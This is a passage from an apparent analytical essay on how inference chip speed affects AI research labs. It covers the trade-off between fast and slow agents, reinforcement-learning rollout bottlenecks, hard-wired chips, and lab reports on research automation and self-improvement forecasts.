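Whether that is a good trade depends on how quickly extra agents lose their value. Using the same kind of discount as the slow-corporations post, with an exponent q,

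effective research labour = speed of each agent × (number of agents)^q

The value of q ranges from 0, where a second agent adds nothing, to 1, where agents never duplicate each other's work. The table compares effective labour at 25 and 260 tokens per second for the same number of chips. The coding columns use the average coding request from the previous section, in which generating tokens took 41% of the time, so generating them faster makes the agent only 1.6 times as fast. The last two columns assume an ideal chip whose total output doesn't fall as each user's speed rises.

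| Value of q | GPU, agents only reason | GPU, agents write and test code | Ideal chip, agents only reason | Ideal chip, agents write and test code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.9× | 0.5× | 5.2× | 1.4× |
| 0.5 | 0.6× | 0.2× | 3.2× | 1.3× |
| 0.7 | 0.2× | 0.1× | 2.0× | 1.1× |

On a GPU, the fast setting is better only if agents spend all their time reasoning and q is below about 0.4. The slow-corporations post's value for a very large staff, 0.3, is low enough, but the AI Futures model's square root corresponds to 0.5, which is too high. For agents that write and test code, q would have to be below about 0.12, so running all of them at the highest speed would almost certainly waste GPUs.

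A laboratory can also run its agents at a moderate speed, or run some fast and others slow. It could run one agent fast when other work is waiting for its answer, and a thousand slow ones to try independent ideas.

A chip that keeps its throughput at high speeds would change the result. OpenAI's Jalapeño chip came fairly close to doing this in the company's own tests with DeepSeek R1. With chips like this, faster inference would be worthwhile for a laboratory in every row of the table, although the gain for coding agents would still be small.

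AutomatedCorp implicitly depends on such hardware. The post assumes that hardware needs rise in proportion to speed, from a fifth of an H100 for a copy at human speed to ten H100s for a copy at 50 times human speed. It mentions that this ignores the savings from running a model slowly. On the GPU in the example, an agent that writes ten times faster needs 300 times as much hardware. With the same share of its chips, AutomatedCorp could therefore run far fewer than 200,000 copies at 50 times human speed, unless its chips were much better at fast inference than that GPU.

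### Generating text for reinforcement learning

Some training also uses inference. In reinforcement learning, a model generates answers, called rollouts, to a set of problems. A scoring program or a second model grades them, and the developer adjusts the weights so that good answers become more likely. The model then generates new answers with its new weights. In ordinary pre-training, the model learns from fixed text and doesn't have to generate any.

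Several groups have measured how long each stage of training takes. *RollPacker* (2025) found that, in a task where a second model graded the answers, generation took 71% of the time, grading 7% and adjusting the weights 22%. *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026) measured 65–72% for generation in two other training set-ups. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) found that generation took at least half the time even for a model with 1.5 billion weights on four older GPUs. Long answers raise the share. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that generation can take 70% of the computing resources when answers run to 16,000 tokens, and that a model with 32 billion weights typically needs 15 to 20 minutes to generate the answers for one training step.

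If generation takes 70% of the time, Amdahl's law says that generating ten times faster would make the whole training step 2.7 times as fast, and that no speedup in generation could make it more than 3.3 times as fast. Smaller gains in real training runs fit this pattern. In the measurements that gave 65–72%, speculative decoding made generation 1.77 times as fast in one set-up and 1.54 times in the other, which made the full step 1.41 and 1.35 times as fast. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), which describes a model for scientific work, reports that doubling the speed of generation made large training runs 1.7 times as fast overall. By Amdahl's law, generation must have taken about 82% of the time in those runs.

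These gains come partly from total throughput and partly from serial speed. A training step begins with a large batch of answers, when generation is limited by the GPU's arithmetic capacity. *EfficientRollout* (2026) found that speculative decoding can even slow generation down during this phase. As the short answers finish, the batch shrinks until only a few very long ones remain. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), the slowest answers determine how long the whole step takes. A 16,000-token answer takes 400 seconds at 40 tokens per second and 16 seconds at 1,000. A laboratory could therefore shorten training steps by sending only the longest answers to fast chips.

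Buying more ordinary GPUs also shortens this stage, since most of the answers don't depend on each other. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026), 64 GPUs each ran a copy of a 14-billion-weight model, which spread out the generation work enough that it was no longer the obvious bottleneck. Adjusting the weights took 104 to 115 seconds per step there, and faster generation can't shorten that.

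### Where a hard-wired chip could fit

A hard-wired chip can't generate the answers for this kind of training, because the weights change at every step. If each step took 20 minutes, a developer would complete more than 4,000 in the two months Taalas says it needs to turn a model into cards.

Programmable SRAM chips don't have this problem. If the network delivers the new weights fast enough, a Cerebras wafer can refill its whole memory in about 0.3 seconds, which is negligible next to a step that takes minutes. But according to the survey, the probabilities that the inference system assigns to each token must match those in the training system, so a different chip or a more compressed number format can cause errors.

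The model that grades the answers usually stays fixed during training, as does the reference model that some methods use to keep the new model from drifting too far, so either could run on a hard-wired chip. But grading took only 7% of the time in the RollPacker measurement, so even instant grading would make training only 1.08 times as fast.

A hard-wired model could also draft tokens for a model in training, as it could for an ordinary service. *NgramRL* (2026) reports that the weights, the KV cache and the optimiser's working data fill the GPU's memory during training and leave little room for a draft model, so a separate chip might help. But the large model changes with every training step, so a fixed draft model matches it less and less well. The Intern-S2 developers retrained their draft model at each step to keep up. On a hard-wired chip, only a small LoRA adapter could change, and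 nobody has shown that updating it would be enough.

Laboratories want their newest model for the agents that help with research. OpenAI's spending on agents for its median researcher rose from about $150 a day in early July 2026 to roughly $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the increase began when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, researchers quadrupled their use within weeks of getting a better model. A hard-wired chip would have given them a faster version of the previous model. It might still be useful for simple, repetitive jobs, such as monitoring training logs, but a model on a GPU can already do these in the background, where nobody is waiting for the results.

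### What the laboratories report

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. By mid-August, its research staff used 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours of running time, or roughly one agent per researcher working around the clock. In the forecasts above, each researcher has 30 to 50 copies, each many times faster than a person.

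Each researcher was also running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company's computing power had grown too. Researchers still stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a very small share of the tokens that agents wrote. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate, and possibly computing power, to become the main limits.

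Anthropic has met a similar limit. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the constraint as Anthropic's model Claude wrote more of the code, and that the company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

There is little independent evidence on how much faster AI makes this work. Epoch AI studied 41 main contributors to the public code of OpenAI's Codex, using AI models to estimate how long each accepted change would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. By these estimates, 8% of the contributors' working days in the second quarter of 2026 produced changes that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats this as an upper limit on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built fewer things or built them differently.

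Cunningham and colleagues try to work out whether gains like these could sustain themselves. They ask whether a better model speeds up research enough to produce the next improvement sooner, and then the next, without more staff or chips. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × extra capability per unit of algorithmic progress > 1

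They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, estimate the first quantity at 1 and the third at 6.5, and conclude that each additional point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported that a model of the later generation made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, while 15% per point would have produced about a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues consider even the fourfold figure too high, because the engineers estimated it themselves, but they also think the gain per point is rising.

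Inference enters their model as an amount of computing power for AI researchers, without any distinction between fast and slow tokens. They estimate the missing second quantity in another way, as

extra research effort per unit of capability = γ × inference's share of research spending

where γ compares the value of a smarter model with the value of running more copies. Older studies put γ at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the 15% threshold at the higher value, inference would have to take half of all research spending, and at the lower value, all of it. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on the actual share. OpenAI has said only that the part of its research computing used for internal coding inference grew 100-fold in six months, without giving the starting point.

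The same kind of formula gives a rough estimate of the effect of cheaper inference. If a lab kept its spending shares constant and the price of inference fell tenfold, total research effort would rise by a factor of 10 raised to the power of inference's share of spending. Research effort would rise by 26% if that share were 10%, and would roughly triple if it were 50%. This one-time gain wouldn't by itself make progress self-sustaining, because the threshold for that depends on how much each new model adds.

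Shorter training could also make any gains from using AI in research compound sooner. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models progress as a series of development cycles, in which each generation of AI helps to build the next, and recommends that companies measure the length of a cycle. Faster generation during reinforcement learning would shorten one stage of the cycle. The effect on the whole cycle depends on how much of it this stage takes up, which the laboratories don't publish.

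None of these forecasts isolates the effect of inference hardware. Forethought holds computing power constant, the slow-corporations post assumes a price for speed, and Cunningham and colleagues measure inference only by quantity. Trammell comes closest, naming faster-running chips as a way to shorten experiments, but he does not estimate their effect. He does propose an experiment that could provide an estimate, in which researchers would give increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much each group achieves in a fixed time. If they also varied the token speed, the results would directly show how many slow agents one fast agent can replace.
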